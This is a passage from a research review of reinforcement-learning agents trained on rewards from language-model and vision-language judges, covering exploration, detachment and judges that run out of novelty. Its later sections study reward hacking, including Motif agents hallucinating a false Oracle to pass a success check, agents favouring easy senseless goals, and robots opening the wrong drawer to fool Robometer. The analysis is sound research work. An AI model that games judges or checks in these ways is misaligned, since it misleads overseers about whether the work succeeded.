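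A count kept over the whole of training would eventually push the agent away from the east. Suppose the agent has opened the western doors 100 times, and the system divides the judge's score for each door by the square root of the number of openings. The east would become less attractive than the west after about 420 trips. The fading reward that causes detachment also makes an agent leave places it has finished exploring, and a fixed judge removes both effects. SENSEI restores some of the pressure to move on by switching from interest to uncertainty.

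*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) suggests that nearby rewards can keep language models from exploring further. When models chose the moves in small grid worlds, they often revisited states they already knew and spent too much time in rewarding areas they had found early. The paper tested 2024 models acting as agents, so the result doesn't show that a judge would value states in the same way.

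A judge's reward does not prevent derailment either, because it leaves the random actions unchanged. It can reward more of the steps along a difficult route, which may help an agent practise it. But the robot arm failed at gripping even though that step earned one of its largest bonuses.

### Nobody appears to have measured detachment under a judge

No published experiment appears to have measured detachment under a judge's reward. The studies of ELLM, Motif, ONI and SENSEI mainly report scores, success rates, achievements and contact with objects. A low score could mean that the agent abandoned a promising route or that it never found one.

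NetHack and Crafter are also poorly suited to testing for this effect. Their worlds change with every episode, so an agent can lose a skill, such as getting past a certain kind of obstacle, but it has no particular place to return to. Montezuma's Revenge would be a better test because its layout is fixed.

Recent tests of language-model agents measure how often or how broadly they explore, which is a different question:

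- *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets agents explore freely for up to 100 steps and measures what share of important states, objects and locations they discover. A location that an agent misses could be on a branch that it abandoned or on one that it never noticed.
- *DORA Explorer* (2026) reports how often agents in text games choose to explore instead of pursuing a goal they know how to reach. A choice to explore doesn't show whether an agent goes back to a place it left.
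- *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) records how often agents go back to locations they have already visited. It found that a small penalty during training broadened exploration and later improved success. But a low rate of return isn't always good, since an agent has to revisit old ground to reach a frontier it left behind.

The two locks from *PC-PG* would make a suitable test if the designers added captions for a judge to score. They could let the agent learn half of one lock, then train it on the other until it masters that one. The main measure would be how many episodes the agent then needs to return to its furthest point in the first lock. The comparison should include a count bonus, a fixed judge, a judge combined with a count over all of training, and an archive.

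Another useful test would be to place the agent partway along the abandoned route. If it continues to the old frontier, it can still follow the route but lacked an incentive to set out. If it wanders off, it has probably forgotten the route. A judge's lasting reward should help more when the agent has forgotten the route than when it lacked an incentive to set out.

### Letting a language model run the archive

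Researchers have instead tested using language models to manage an archive of states. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (IGE; Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses GPT-4 to pick the most promising stored state to return to, choose the actions to try from there, and decide whether each new state is interesting enough to keep. The original Go-Explore used hand-written rules or chance for these tasks. IGE also gives the model a list of the actions it has already tried from each stored state.

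IGE returns to earlier places by loading saved states, so neither a fading bonus nor catastrophic forgetting can cause detachment. But it doesn't train an agent or turn the model's judgments into a reward, so its results don't show whether an agent trained on a judge's reward would go back to a place it had abandoned.

Lu and colleagues tested IGE on three kinds of task. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. IGE solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations and was on average 70.8 percent faster than depth-first search, a standard method that follows one sequence of steps to its end before trying another. In BabyAI, the grid world with written instructions, IGE had 250 steps to solve each task. On the hardest type, putting one object next to another, it succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for ReAct, a common design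 in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting.

The remaining tasks came from TextWorld, a collection of text games. In one, the player has to find a recipe, gather the ingredients from a 13-room house and cook them correctly. IGE succeeded 92 percent of the time and ReAct 56 percent. In another, the player looks for a coin in a maze of 40 rooms. The shortest route takes 20 steps, and the player is allowed 25. IGE almost always found this route, while the other methods never found the coin. The model chose rooms with untried exits and dropped those whose exits it had exhausted. This behaviour would bring an agent back to the unexplored half of the western maze.

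Lu and colleagues replaced the model's jobs one at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows success rates in percent, over 100 problems for the Game of 24 and 25 runs for each of the other tasks.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, placing objects | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IGE | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of stored state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
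| Every new state enters the archive | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three of these changes | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| No list of actions already tried | 33 | 72 | 72 |
| Original Go-Explore with visit counts | 38 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing good actions mattered most in the two longer tasks. In BabyAI, choosing at random where to return reduced success from 84 to 48 percent. Filtering the archive seems to have helped too, but the size of that benefit is uncertain because the margins of error were 10 to 20 percentage points.

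The last row is a harsh comparison because the original Go-Explore used millions or billions of steps, whereas here it had a few hundred at most. Random actions alone reduced IGE's success in the cooking game to zero, so the original method's low scores don't show that its way of choosing states was bad.

### States that the model rejects

The filter creates a new way to lose a promising place. In BabyAI, the archive held about 204 states without the filter and 26 with it. If the model rejects the only state from which the agent could have reached the goal, the agent can't select that state again. The original Go-Explore can also lose a useful difference by grouping two unlike screens into one cell, but it can always select any cell in its archive.

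In IGE's standard procedure, a rejected state can get another chance, because the agent may reach it again from another stored state and the model then makes a new decision. This helps if the model's errors are independent, but not if it consistently undervalues a certain kind of state. Suppose the errors are independent, a solution depends on ten states, and the model wrongly rejects each one 5 percent of the time. If it sees each state only once, the chance that it keeps all ten is about 60 percent. If it sees each state three times, the chance rises to 99.9 percent.

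Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that rates everything purple as uninteresting and so never explores purple states. They report seeing no such problem in their experiments. However, they don't report how many useful states the model rejected, and the success rates show only the net effect of its filtering. The filter might have removed a few essential states and still helped overall by removing many useless ones.

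BabyAI is small enough for researchers to measure this loss directly. They could save every rejected state and use an ordinary search program to find which ones lay on a short route to the goal. They could then restore those states to the archive in failed runs and see whether IGE succeeded. In the cooking game, the model judges new states and also removes old ones, so the check should cover both.

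A cautious design could keep rejected states in a second archive and occasionally return to one at random. This would use some steps, but no single mistake by the model could permanently rule out a place.

### Longer games and newer models

In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, Kim and Hwang (2025) tested IGE on ten longer text games from the Jericho collection. They used GPT-4.1-mini and allowed each method 1,000 actions per run. IGE scored higher than ReAct in six games, tied in two and scored lower in two. The table shows average scores over three runs for five of the games, and also includes scores for GLoW, the method Kim and Hwang propose.

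| Game | ReAct | IGE | GLoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deephome | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 |
| Detective | 113.3 | 316.7 | 310.0 |
| Ludicorp | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 |
| Zork1 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 |
| Ztuu | 18.7 | 15.0 | 29.3 |

Returning to stored states helped a great deal in Deephome but not in Zork1. One obstacle in Zork1 is a troll near the cellar that stops players who haven't brought the sword. A model that uses only the current state may not detect that several attempts have failed there for the same reason.

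GLoW therefore keeps the five best complete attempts as well as individual states. A language model compares these attempts and estimates two values for each important state: the score that attempts have reached from there, and the further progress the agent might make if it overcame the obstacle there. This can make the agent more likely to return to a place where good attempts keep failing. When Kim and Hwang removed this analysis but kept the stored attempts, the average score in Zork1 fell from 73 to 62, though the results varied too much over three runs to measure the analysis's contribution precisely.

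GLoW's score in Zork1 also depended on how many attempts it made from each chosen state. It averaged 73 points with three attempts and about 59 with either one or five. Kim and Hwang suggest that five attempts leave too few opportunities to switch to another state. Even the best version scored less than XTX, an earlier agent that also returns to promising states but learns by reinforcement. XTX scored 103 in Zork1 after 800,000 actions.

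Language models can fail to retrace their steps even with a complete record of them. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s, with the full history of each game in the prompt. In Wishbringer, most of the models struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only needed to reverse their earlier directions. The best model, GPT-5, completed an average of 37.8 percent of the games' checkpoints without hints. These results are from mid-2025, and the study did not use a judge's reward. Phan and colleagues also found that models played notably better when they could restore any earlier point in the game, which spared them the journey back.

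## Running out of things the judge finds interesting

An agent that finds its way back to the edge of explored territory still needs an incentive to explore further. A fixed judge's reward doesn't fade over training as a count bonus does, but it can fail to guide the agent if the agent has mastered everything the judge rewards, or if the judge never rewards a step the agent needs.

### A high reward that no longer guides

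The two kinds of exhaustion look different in a training log. As a count bonus runs out, the agent's intrinsic reward per episode falls towards zero. When an agent has mastered everything a judge values, its reward per episode is at its highest. Many learning algorithms adjust the policy according to

advantage = return received − return expected

In the earlier example, a judge rewards each of 30 events once per episode. If each event is worth 1 point and the agent achieves all 30 every time, its expected and actual returns are both 30, so the advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. If the agent tries something unfamiliar and misses one event as a result, the advantage is −1, and training discourages the attempt. With a discount, the agent can still increase its return by finishing sooner, but this only makes it faster at what it already does.

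A step that the judge omits doesn't show up in the log, because the agent gets the same reward whether or not it discovers the step.

The ELLM experiments show how short a judge's list of goals can be. Du and colleagues report that Codex suggested 51 different actions, 15 of them sensible, and that the agents earned rewards for 21 actions, 10 of them sensible. An agent that achieved all 21 in an episode would have had almost no reward left to earn. But ELLM's agents averaged only about six of the game's achievements per episode, so they probably never came close to finishing the list, and their results can't show what happens to an agent that does.

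### The pickaxe that Codex never suggested

The same experiments do contain a clear case of an omitted step, because Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. Du and colleagues warn that such omissions can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. In Crafter, 10 other achievements depend on the pickaxe: collecting and placing stone, making two stone tools, building a furnace, collecting coal, iron and diamonds, and making two iron tools. An agent that never makes a wooden pickaxe can unlock at most 11 of the 22 achievements.

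ELLM's rewards also made the pickaxe less useful than it should have been. The system rewarded attempts even when they failed, so the agent sometimes earned the reward for mining stone without having a pickaxe.

The effect of this omission on learning is hard to measure. Du and colleagues later gave their agents the task of mining stone, which requires making the pickaxe first. With a reward only at the end, agents from every exploration method failed, including those that had used no judge, so the task may simply have been too long. They then rewarded each step, and ELLM had at least some success on this and all their other follow-up tasks. An agent can therefore still learn a step the judge omits if another reward covers it.

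The prompt may have contributed to the problem, because it listed verbs such as "make" but no nouns, and a description of the current scene doesn't mention a pickaxe that the agent has yet to make. Codex also dates from 2021. A current model would probably suggest a pickaxe in a game so similar to Minecraft, but it could still leave the same kind of gap in a game with unfamiliar rules.

Du and colleagues propose four remedies:

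- **Add a novelty bonus such as RND.** The agent would earn something for its first pickaxe whether or not the judge had thought of it, but it would have to make that first one by chance.
- **Tell the language model what the agent has achieved.** The model could then move on from mastered goals, though a list of achievements doesn't reveal which goals are missing.
- **Put facts about the game in the prompt.** This works if the designers know which facts matter.
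- **Fine-tune the model on data from the task.** This requires data in which the missing skill appears.

Asking the judge to compare events might also help. A judge that never suggests making a pickaxe may still rank "You made a wooden pickaxe" above "You bumped into a tree". But it can make this comparison only after some agent has made a pickaxe.

### When the judgments come from a fixed collection

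Motif's judge compares screens from games that an earlier agent played, so its reward model may be unable to reward events that agent never reached. In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues tested how much this matters by discarding some of the pairs of screens. In one series of tests, they removed every pair with a screen from a game whose score was in the top or bottom 5, 15, 25 or 35 percent. In another, they removed every pair with a screen from a game that scored more than 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400 points.

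Agents trained on the resulting rewards, together with the task reward, did slightly worse when Klissarov and colleagues removed the top and bottom 25 percent, or all games above 700 points, which left around 100,000 of the 500,000 pairs. Their performance collapsed only at the most severe cut in each series, which left a few tens of thousands of pairs.

These cuts reduce the amount of data as well as its variety. If the two screens in a pair are independent, keeping the middle 50 percent of games keeps about 0.5² = 25 percent of the pairs, or 125,000. Keeping the middle 30 percent keeps about 0.3² = 9 percent, or 45,000. The collapse may have come from too few comparisons. Training a reward model on 45,000 pairs drawn at random from the whole collection would help test this.

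The range of scores is also only a rough measure of variety, because a low-scoring game can contain many different messages. Still, the experiment suggests that a reward model can be useful well beyond the level of play it was trained on. Klissarov and colleagues report that Motif's agents sometimes performed twice as well as the agent that had supplied the screens.

SENSEI provides better evidence that the initial collection of pictures shapes what an agent pursues. In 2025, Sancaktar and colleagues compared two collections from the simulated desk, using the same hand-written judge for both so that GPT-4's mistakes would not affect the result. One came from Plan2Explore, which sometimes closed the sliding cabinet or pushed the upright block off the table while stretching the arm. Agents trained on rewards from this collection concentrated on the cabinet and the block.

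The second collection came from CEE-US, a curiosity method that has direct access to the objects' positions and had produced more complex interactions. The resulting agents spent more time with the ball, the flat block and the drawer. Agents trained on GPT-4's judgments of the first collection behaved similarly to those trained on the hand-written judge's, but made less contact overall. Each version had only three runs, but the judge was the same for both collections, so its preferences can't explain the difference in results between them.

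A judge may favor something that the reward model distilled from it was never trained to score. SENSEI's prompt for the desk gives a stack of objects as an example of an interesting arrangement. If no picture in the collection shows a stack, GPT-4 can never choose one, and the reward model's score for a stack will be only a guess.

Sancaktar and colleagues propose fixing this with new rounds of judging. GPT-4 would compare pictures from SENSEI's own exploration, and a new reward model would learn from those choices. They have not tested the idea, but it is unlikely to be too expensive or slow. At their prices, 200,000 comparisons would cost $400 to $800. The original round of judging took about 40 minutes on 200 processors, and training the reward model took 20 more.

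New rounds can only add events that the agent has come across, and they don't help if the judge undervalues a step. They also help less when there is little new material to judge. ONI judges new captions throughout training. When Zheng and colleagues ran its language model on four graphics processors instead of one, it judged many more captions, but the agents did no better. The researchers conclude that many of the extra labels were probably redundant.

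SENSEI comes closest to showing exhaustion directly in its runs with the judge's reward alone. On the desk, these agents mostly handled the buttons, the drawer and the flat block. They largely ignored the cabinet, the upright block and the ball, which are further from the arm's starting position. Sancaktar and colleagues explain that once the agent finds a high reward nearby, it has no incentive to explore further. A judge's reward can therefore stop guiding exploration before the agent has mastered everything of interest.

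### Why removing duplicates broke ONI's ranking

ONI-ranking keeps a list of captions from the agent's games and sends random pairs from it to the judge. Zheng and colleagues compared a version that added every caption to the list, including repeats, with one that added each different caption only once. Without duplicates, the list stopped growing at about 70,000 captions, and the agent failed to learn. The agent probably didn't run out of things the judge finds interesting, although the result looks that way.

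Zheng and colleagues suspect that removing duplicates left too few comparisons of the most frequent captions, such as the blank one the agent gets when the game shows no message. Without duplicates, the list has 70,000 captions, and about one random pair in 35,000 includes the blank one. If the list kept its duplicates and 30 percent of its captions were blank, about half of all pairs would include a blank caption, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

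A bad score for the blank caption could affect the rewards for all other captions. ONI-ranking rewards only captions that score above a running average over the agent's experience, and blank captions strongly influence that average. If the reward model scores them too high, the average rises, and useful captions may fall below it and receive no reward.

Undersampling can't be the whole explanation, because ONI-classification also sends each caption to the judge only once, yet learns well. The difference may be that its judge labels each caption "helpful" or "unhelpful" independently, while a score learned from comparisons depends on what the judge compared the caption with.

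The levelling off at 70,000 does not mean the agent had mastered what the judge valued. The list includes every caption the agent encountered, whether or not the judge approved of it, and an agent that isn't learning will probably encounter little that is new. The list kept growing steadily when duplicates were included, but that count includes every repeat, so its growth isn't evidence of lasting variety.

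### Showing the judge an archive of past tasks

Unlike a judge that sees only the current caption, the one in OMNI, the system by Zhang and colleagues, knows which tasks the agent already does well. *OMNI-EPIC*, from 2024, extends this to an archive that can grow without limit. The system works in a cycle:

1. It picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including failed ones. A language model uses them to propose a new task in words.
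2. A language model writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to correct it.
3. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. The system discards the task if the model finds it uninteresting.
4. An agent practises the task, starting from a policy that solved a similar one. If it fails, the system modifies the task and tries again a limited number of times. Both solved and failed tasks enter the archive.

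The agent practises tasks the judge finds interesting, while its reward comes from code written for each task. The experiments used a small simulated robot that could move, turn and jump. In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. Of the 23 tasks in this run, agents learned 16 and failed to learn 6, and the judge rejected only 1 as uninteresting.

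The system also adapted to failures. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks no longer involved pushing objects across platforms. This kept the tasks learnable, but it could also create a new gap in training, because the agents would have had no practice if a later task required pushing a box across a platform.

### Does the variety keep growing?

*OMNI-EPIC* measures variety in two ways. For the first, the system generated tasks without training any agents and treated every task as solved. A language model converted each task's description and code into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to two coordinates. They divided the resulting map into a grid and counted the squares containing at least one task.

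The full system filled more squares than a version without the archive and a version without any judgment of interest. In a run of 200 rounds, it proposed tasks with levers and moving platforms, although its three starting tasks had no moving objects. The paper describes the differences in variety as statistically significant, but each method had only three runs. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so all three of a given method's results would beat all three of another's by chance one time in 20, which is right at the usual threshold for significance. This measurement also covers only what the system proposed, not what agents could learn.

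The second measurement comes from five runs in which agents did train. It counts the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the system eventually solved, and that a language model judged interesting given the tasks already solved. The count was still rising when the runs ended.

A rising count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a running total can never fall. Suppose each new task has an 80 percent chance of counting at first, and this chance halves every 50 tasks. The total would eventually level off at about 58, but after 23 tasks it would be about 16, compared with 18 if the chance had stayed at 80 percent. That difference would be hard to detect in five runs, even though only the first system would be running out of tasks that count.

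The measurement also relies on a language model to judge what is interesting. If the model that proposes tasks and the one that counts them overlook the same kinds of task, the count can keep rising while those kinds never appear. The automatic success tests add more uncertainty. In a study with 50 people, participants' judgments of whether the robot had succeeded matched the tests 72.7 percent of the time.

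The paper therefore shows that an archive and a judgment of what is interesting increase variety over short runs. Its suggestion that longer runs could produce new environments endlessly remains a hypothesis.

### How narrow is a language model's taste?

Language models tend to repeat themselves. *OMNI-EPIC* produced less varied tasks without its archive, which fits what Lee and colleagues found with robot arrangements in 2025 and what Molinaro and colleagues found with potion recipes in 2026.

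A judge's preferences can also be narrow for reasons that have little to do with the game. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 generally preferred longer messages. A reward model that learns this preference may undervalue a useful event just because the game describes it in few words.

These findings make it plausible that judges run out of things they find interesting because their taste is narrow, but most of the findings are about models that choose or propose goals rather than judge them. A model that proposes a narrow range of tasks may still recognise a good task outside that range. Nobody appears to have measured whether a judge's narrow taste leaves an agent trained on its reward with fewer skills.

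Crafter would suit such a measurement because its 22 achievements are known. Researchers could train an agent on a judge's reward until the reward stopped rising, then record which achievements were missing. They could continue training copies of the agent with the same judge, with an added novelty bonus, with a new round of judging, or with a judge that is given a record of the agent's achievements. If only the copies trained with one of these changes unlocked more achievements, the original reward had stopped guiding the agent. Training another copy with a reward for the missing achievements would show whether the agent could learn them at all.

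### Following learning progress instead

Learning progress offers a way to move on from mastered goals without asking a judge what is new. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language model to estimate the chance that the agent will succeed at a goal g, and keeps earlier versions of the estimator. The estimated progress is

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C is the estimated chance of success. If the chance has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, progress is 0.4. Once the agent succeeds every time, progress falls to zero, and the agent mostly chooses other goals.

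The test world, Little-Zoo, is a text game in which the agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. The experiment used 25,000 goals, 80 percent of which were impossible with the objects available. Only about 0.1 percent, or 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore, the hardest category. An agent that chose goals at random for all 500,000 episodes would spend about 400,000 of them on impossible goals and 500 on carnivores.

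*MAGELLAN* compared ways of choosing goals over eight runs each. An agent that used its estimates reached a success rate of at least 90 percent in every category. The only other method to do so learned faster, but it relied on experts to sort the goals into groups beforehand. The estimates also carried over to goals the agent had never practised, where they were off by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

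Learning progress can run out too. In one test, the researchers replaced all the goals when the agent had mastered picking up objects and growing plants but was making no progress on anything else. Its estimates of learning progress were then all zero, so it in effect had to choose goals at random. Only about one goal in 143 involved growing a herbivore, the next category up. The method with expert groups found new areas of progress sooner, because all the impossible goals were in a single group that it could easily avoid.

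The estimator can also leave out goals. At the end of training, it grouped a few of the carnivore goals with the impossible ones. A goal whose estimated chance of success stays near zero shows no progress, so the agent practises it only after choosing it at random.

*MAGELLAN* also doesn't invent goals. Its estimates could help the agent notice when it started to improve at making a wooden pickaxe, but only if that goal were already on the list. If the goal were missing, as it was from Codex's suggestions, measuring progress on the other goals wouldn't add it. Once the agent had mastered the whole list, its progress would be zero on every goal, and it would have no reason to look for new ones.

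Designers could still use the estimates to detect when a list has run out. If an agent is making no progress on a goal, a high chance of success means that it has mastered the goal, and a low chance means that the goal is impossible or that the agent is stuck. A system could ask a language model for new goals when the agent has mastered most of the list, and for easier intermediate steps when it is failing at most of the list without improving. *OMNI-EPIC* names choosing tasks by learning progress as a direction for future work, but its experiments didn't include it.

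## Winning approval without deserving it

An agent that has mastered everything useful can still increase its reward by finding events that the judge overrates. This can happen even when every caption is accurate and the agent never repeats itself. It can also happen when the judge is right about almost every event, because training steers the agent towards whatever earns the most reward.

### Why training finds rare mistakes

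Suppose a judge wrongly scores one event in a thousand as 1 and correctly scores the rest as 0. A person who checks 100 random verdicts has a 90 percent chance of finding no errors.

Many training methods discourage the agent from moving too far from its starting policy. They maximise the average reward minus λ times a measure of that distance, so λ is the price of change. The best policy under this rule chooses each course of action in proportion to

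old probability × e^(reward/λ)

If 1/λ is 5, the formula multiplies the weight of the overrated events by e⁵, or about 148, and their share of what the agent does grows from 0.1 percent to 13 percent. If 1/λ is 10, their share grows to 96 percent.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *CriticHack* to show that, when training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for the outcomes it can replace. An outcome with an undeserved reward can therefore become more common even if real success earns more. Its reward only has to exceed what the agent usually earns, which is very little at the start of training.

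The formula describes an ideal learner that can already produce the event. A real agent has to come across it first, so an agent that explores better is also more likely to find the judge's mistakes.

### What Motif's judge overrates

Klissarov and colleagues warn that Llama 2's preference for longer messages may make Motif's reward worse. The reward model ranks some longer trivial messages near the top, including one about hearing a guard's footsteps.

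Length doesn't fully explain the ranking. The short message "It's a wall." also ranked near the top, and a long message in which someone scolds the player was among the lowest. The network trained on the judge's choices, rather than the judge itself, may have introduced the error of ranking "It's a wall." so highly. When the judge, Llama 2, compared an empty message with "It's solid stone.", which the game also shows when the agent bumps into something, it chose neither. But one comparison can't settle this.

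An agent could exploit a preference for length because NetHack often reports several events in one message. In one highly ranked message, the player hits a monster and the monster bites back. If the sentence about the bite raises the score, the agent benefits from being bitten. Klissarov and colleagues didn't measure whether their agents learned to exploit this.

A judge can also approve of useless events by following its instructions too literally. In one experiment, the prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat. The resulting agent killed 150 percent more monsters than one whose judge had no hints about good play. But the messages that rose most in the ranking included "You miss the newt" and a question asking whether to really attack the little dog, the player's pet. Under the standard prompt, messages about hurting the pet had ranked among the lowest.

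### Why senseless goals earned so much reward in ELLM

ELLM offers a way to measure undeserved approval, because Du and colleagues compared the goals the language model suggested with the goals agents were rewarded for. They made this comparison for both their main prompt and the prompt with only two example goals.

| Kind of goal | Main prompt: suggested | Main prompt: rewarded | Two-example prompt: suggested | Two-example prompt: rewarded |
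|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense, such as attacking a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Unsuited to the current scene | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

Du and colleagues explain that agents can never achieve the impossible goals and can't achieve most of the goals that don't suit the scene, such as drinking water when there is none nearby. These goals earn almost no reward, so the other two kinds make up a larger share of the goals that are rewarded.

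This explains only part of the increase. Removing the unachievable goals would raise the share of senseless ones under the main prompt from 16.4 to about 20 percent, not to 32.4 percent. Under both prompts, senseless goals earned rewards about twice as often as sensible ones, relative to how often the model suggested each.

A likely reason is that many senseless goals are easy. The agent earns the reward just by attempting the action in front of the right object, and it can find grass to "mine" almost anywhere, whereas it has to search for a skeleton to attack. When two goals earn similar rewards, training favours the one that takes less effort, whether or not it makes sense.

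Senseless goals did little harm in Crafter. Agents did about as well with the second prompt, although more than half of their rewarded goals made no sense. Each goal earned a reward only once per episode, and a pointless attempt to mine grass wasted little time. Such goals would do more harm in a world where attempting them was slow or dangerous.

### Motif's false Oracle

The best-known exploit in this area comes from Motif's hardest task, which gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in NetHack's dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues report that agents trained on both the judge's reward and the task reward succeeded in about 30 percent of games, while *AI Finds A Way* gives the figure as 40 percent. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agents almost never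 went past the first level. The agents had learned a different way to succeed:

1. The agent survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse. It then starts to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other creatures and characters.
3. It finds another monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks first.
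4. If the agent survives and is still hallucinating, the monster may come to look like the Oracle. The game environment registers a character nearby that looks like the Oracle and declares the task complete.

This trick exploited the task's own success check, not the judge. Llama 2 compared game messages before training began and did not decide whether an agent had found the Oracle. Any agent that did the same thing would have passed the check.

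Klissarov and colleagues blame the combination of the two rewards and call the problem "misalignment by composition". In their account, agents behave acceptably when trained on either reward alone, but training on both leads to behaviour that nobody wanted. Agents trained only on the task reward didn't discover the trick. Agents trained on both learned new abilities from the judge's reward and used them to exploit the check because doing so earned task reward.

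The evidence doesn't show that the combination itself caused the problem. The check had the same flaw when agents trained on the task reward alone, but those agents made no progress on this task. A method that made them equally skilled without a judge might have led them to the same trick. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the researchers suspected the judge's reward had led the agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, any method that greatly improves exploration could lead agents to flaws in a task's check that weaker agents never reach.

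Klissarov and colleagues also built a "sober" version of the task, in which success counts only if the agent stands by the Oracle while not hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still succeeded in some games, though less often than when the trick was allowed. Agents with the judge's reward alone did only slightly better than the comparison methods.

### A different prompt and a different behaviour

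Rewording the judge's prompt also stopped the agents from using the trick. The new prompt was for the same kind of comparison, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and instructed the model to comment on its uncertainty and pick the message most likely to show improvement towards the goal. It didn't mention hallucination or the Oracle. Agents trained with this prompt, still using both rewards, learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle.

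According to Klissarov and colleagues, the new wording changed some of Llama 2's preferences, which changed the reward model and therefore what the agents learned to do. On the score task, where many styles of play can succeed, the new prompt made no significant difference.

Rewording the prompt is an unreliable defence. Nobody could have predicted from the two prompts that one would lead to hallucinogens and the other to the stairs, and the researchers tried only one alternative. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports similar fragility in vision-language models that judge robots, where paraphrasing the instruction can lead to contradictory rewards for the same recorded behaviour.

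Agents also completed the original Oracle task much more consistently when the judge was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than when it was a smaller version. Under the standard prompt, at least part of that gain probably came from agents performing the trick more reliably, so the higher success rate was not clear evidence that the larger model was a better judge.

### An early test that found no reward hacking

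Some agents have trained on a flawed judge's reward without visible collapse. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) used versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to judge whether an agent had reached a goal such as lifting an object in a simulated house or opening an app on a phone. CLIP compared the current image with the agent's goal and with other possible goals. The system turned the similarities into probabilities, and the agent earned a reward of 1 if its goal's probability exceeded a threshold.

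The agents trained only on this reward while Baumli and colleagues tracked their real success. The reward and real success rose together. CLIP's mistakes left a systematic gap between them, but the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Larger versions of CLIP judged more accurately and produced more successful agents.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. The episode ended as soon as CLIP reported success, so an agent could collect at most one false reward per episode. Baumli and colleagues also defined reward hacking as a fall in true reward while the judge's reward keeps rising, so an agent that gets better at the task while also getting better at exploiting the judge's mistakes wouldn't count.

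Gumbsch and colleagues got a much worse result in 2026, when the judge's reward rose but their simulated robot never assembled the nut. The robot learned almost nothing useful, so anyone who measured real success would have noticed the problem, whereas a partial failure is harder to detect.

### Robots that improve and cheat at the same time

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The judge was Robometer, a vision-language model built to score robot videos, which estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. The researchers used the simulator's internal data to record which drawer the robot opened. At the start, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and the upper drawer instead in 14.1 percent.

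| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, a second vision-language judge | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own record of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The robot succeeded more often after training with each of the three rewards, but with either judge it also learned to open the wrong drawer. Someone who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training had worked.

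Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot, Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because Robometer scored them far above the failures they replaced, as the rule from the start of this section predicts. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt earned the average score for its type and 1/λ were 2, the rule would raise successes to about 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures to about 23 percent. The measured results were 27 and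 25 percent.

The problem also appeared on a real robot, where Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies without further training, with 120 attempts for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent before training to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, and to 10.0 percent with the simulator's reward.

Stronger optimisation can turn this partial failure into the kind that Baumli and colleagues were looking for. In a simpler setup, the learner chose only among 24 fixed noise sequences that shaped the robot's movements. With one training algorithm, it settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and success fell in both runs.

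These robots had a specific instruction to follow. For an agent that explores for its own sake, opening the upper drawer might be a good discovery. The experiments are still relevant because an exploring agent also begins with mostly useless behaviour, so anything that merely looks like progress can earn more reward than its usual attempts. No comparable test appears to exist for a language-model judge in a game such as NetHack. To run one, researchers would need to record useful events independently of the messages that the judge reads.

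### When the agent writes what the judge reads

Motif's agents could influence which messages appeared but not their wording. To get an approved message, they had to make something happen in the game. But an agent that writes part of the judge's input can improve that text without improving its behavior. Examples include agents that explain their own actions and agents in games where players can name objects or leave notes.

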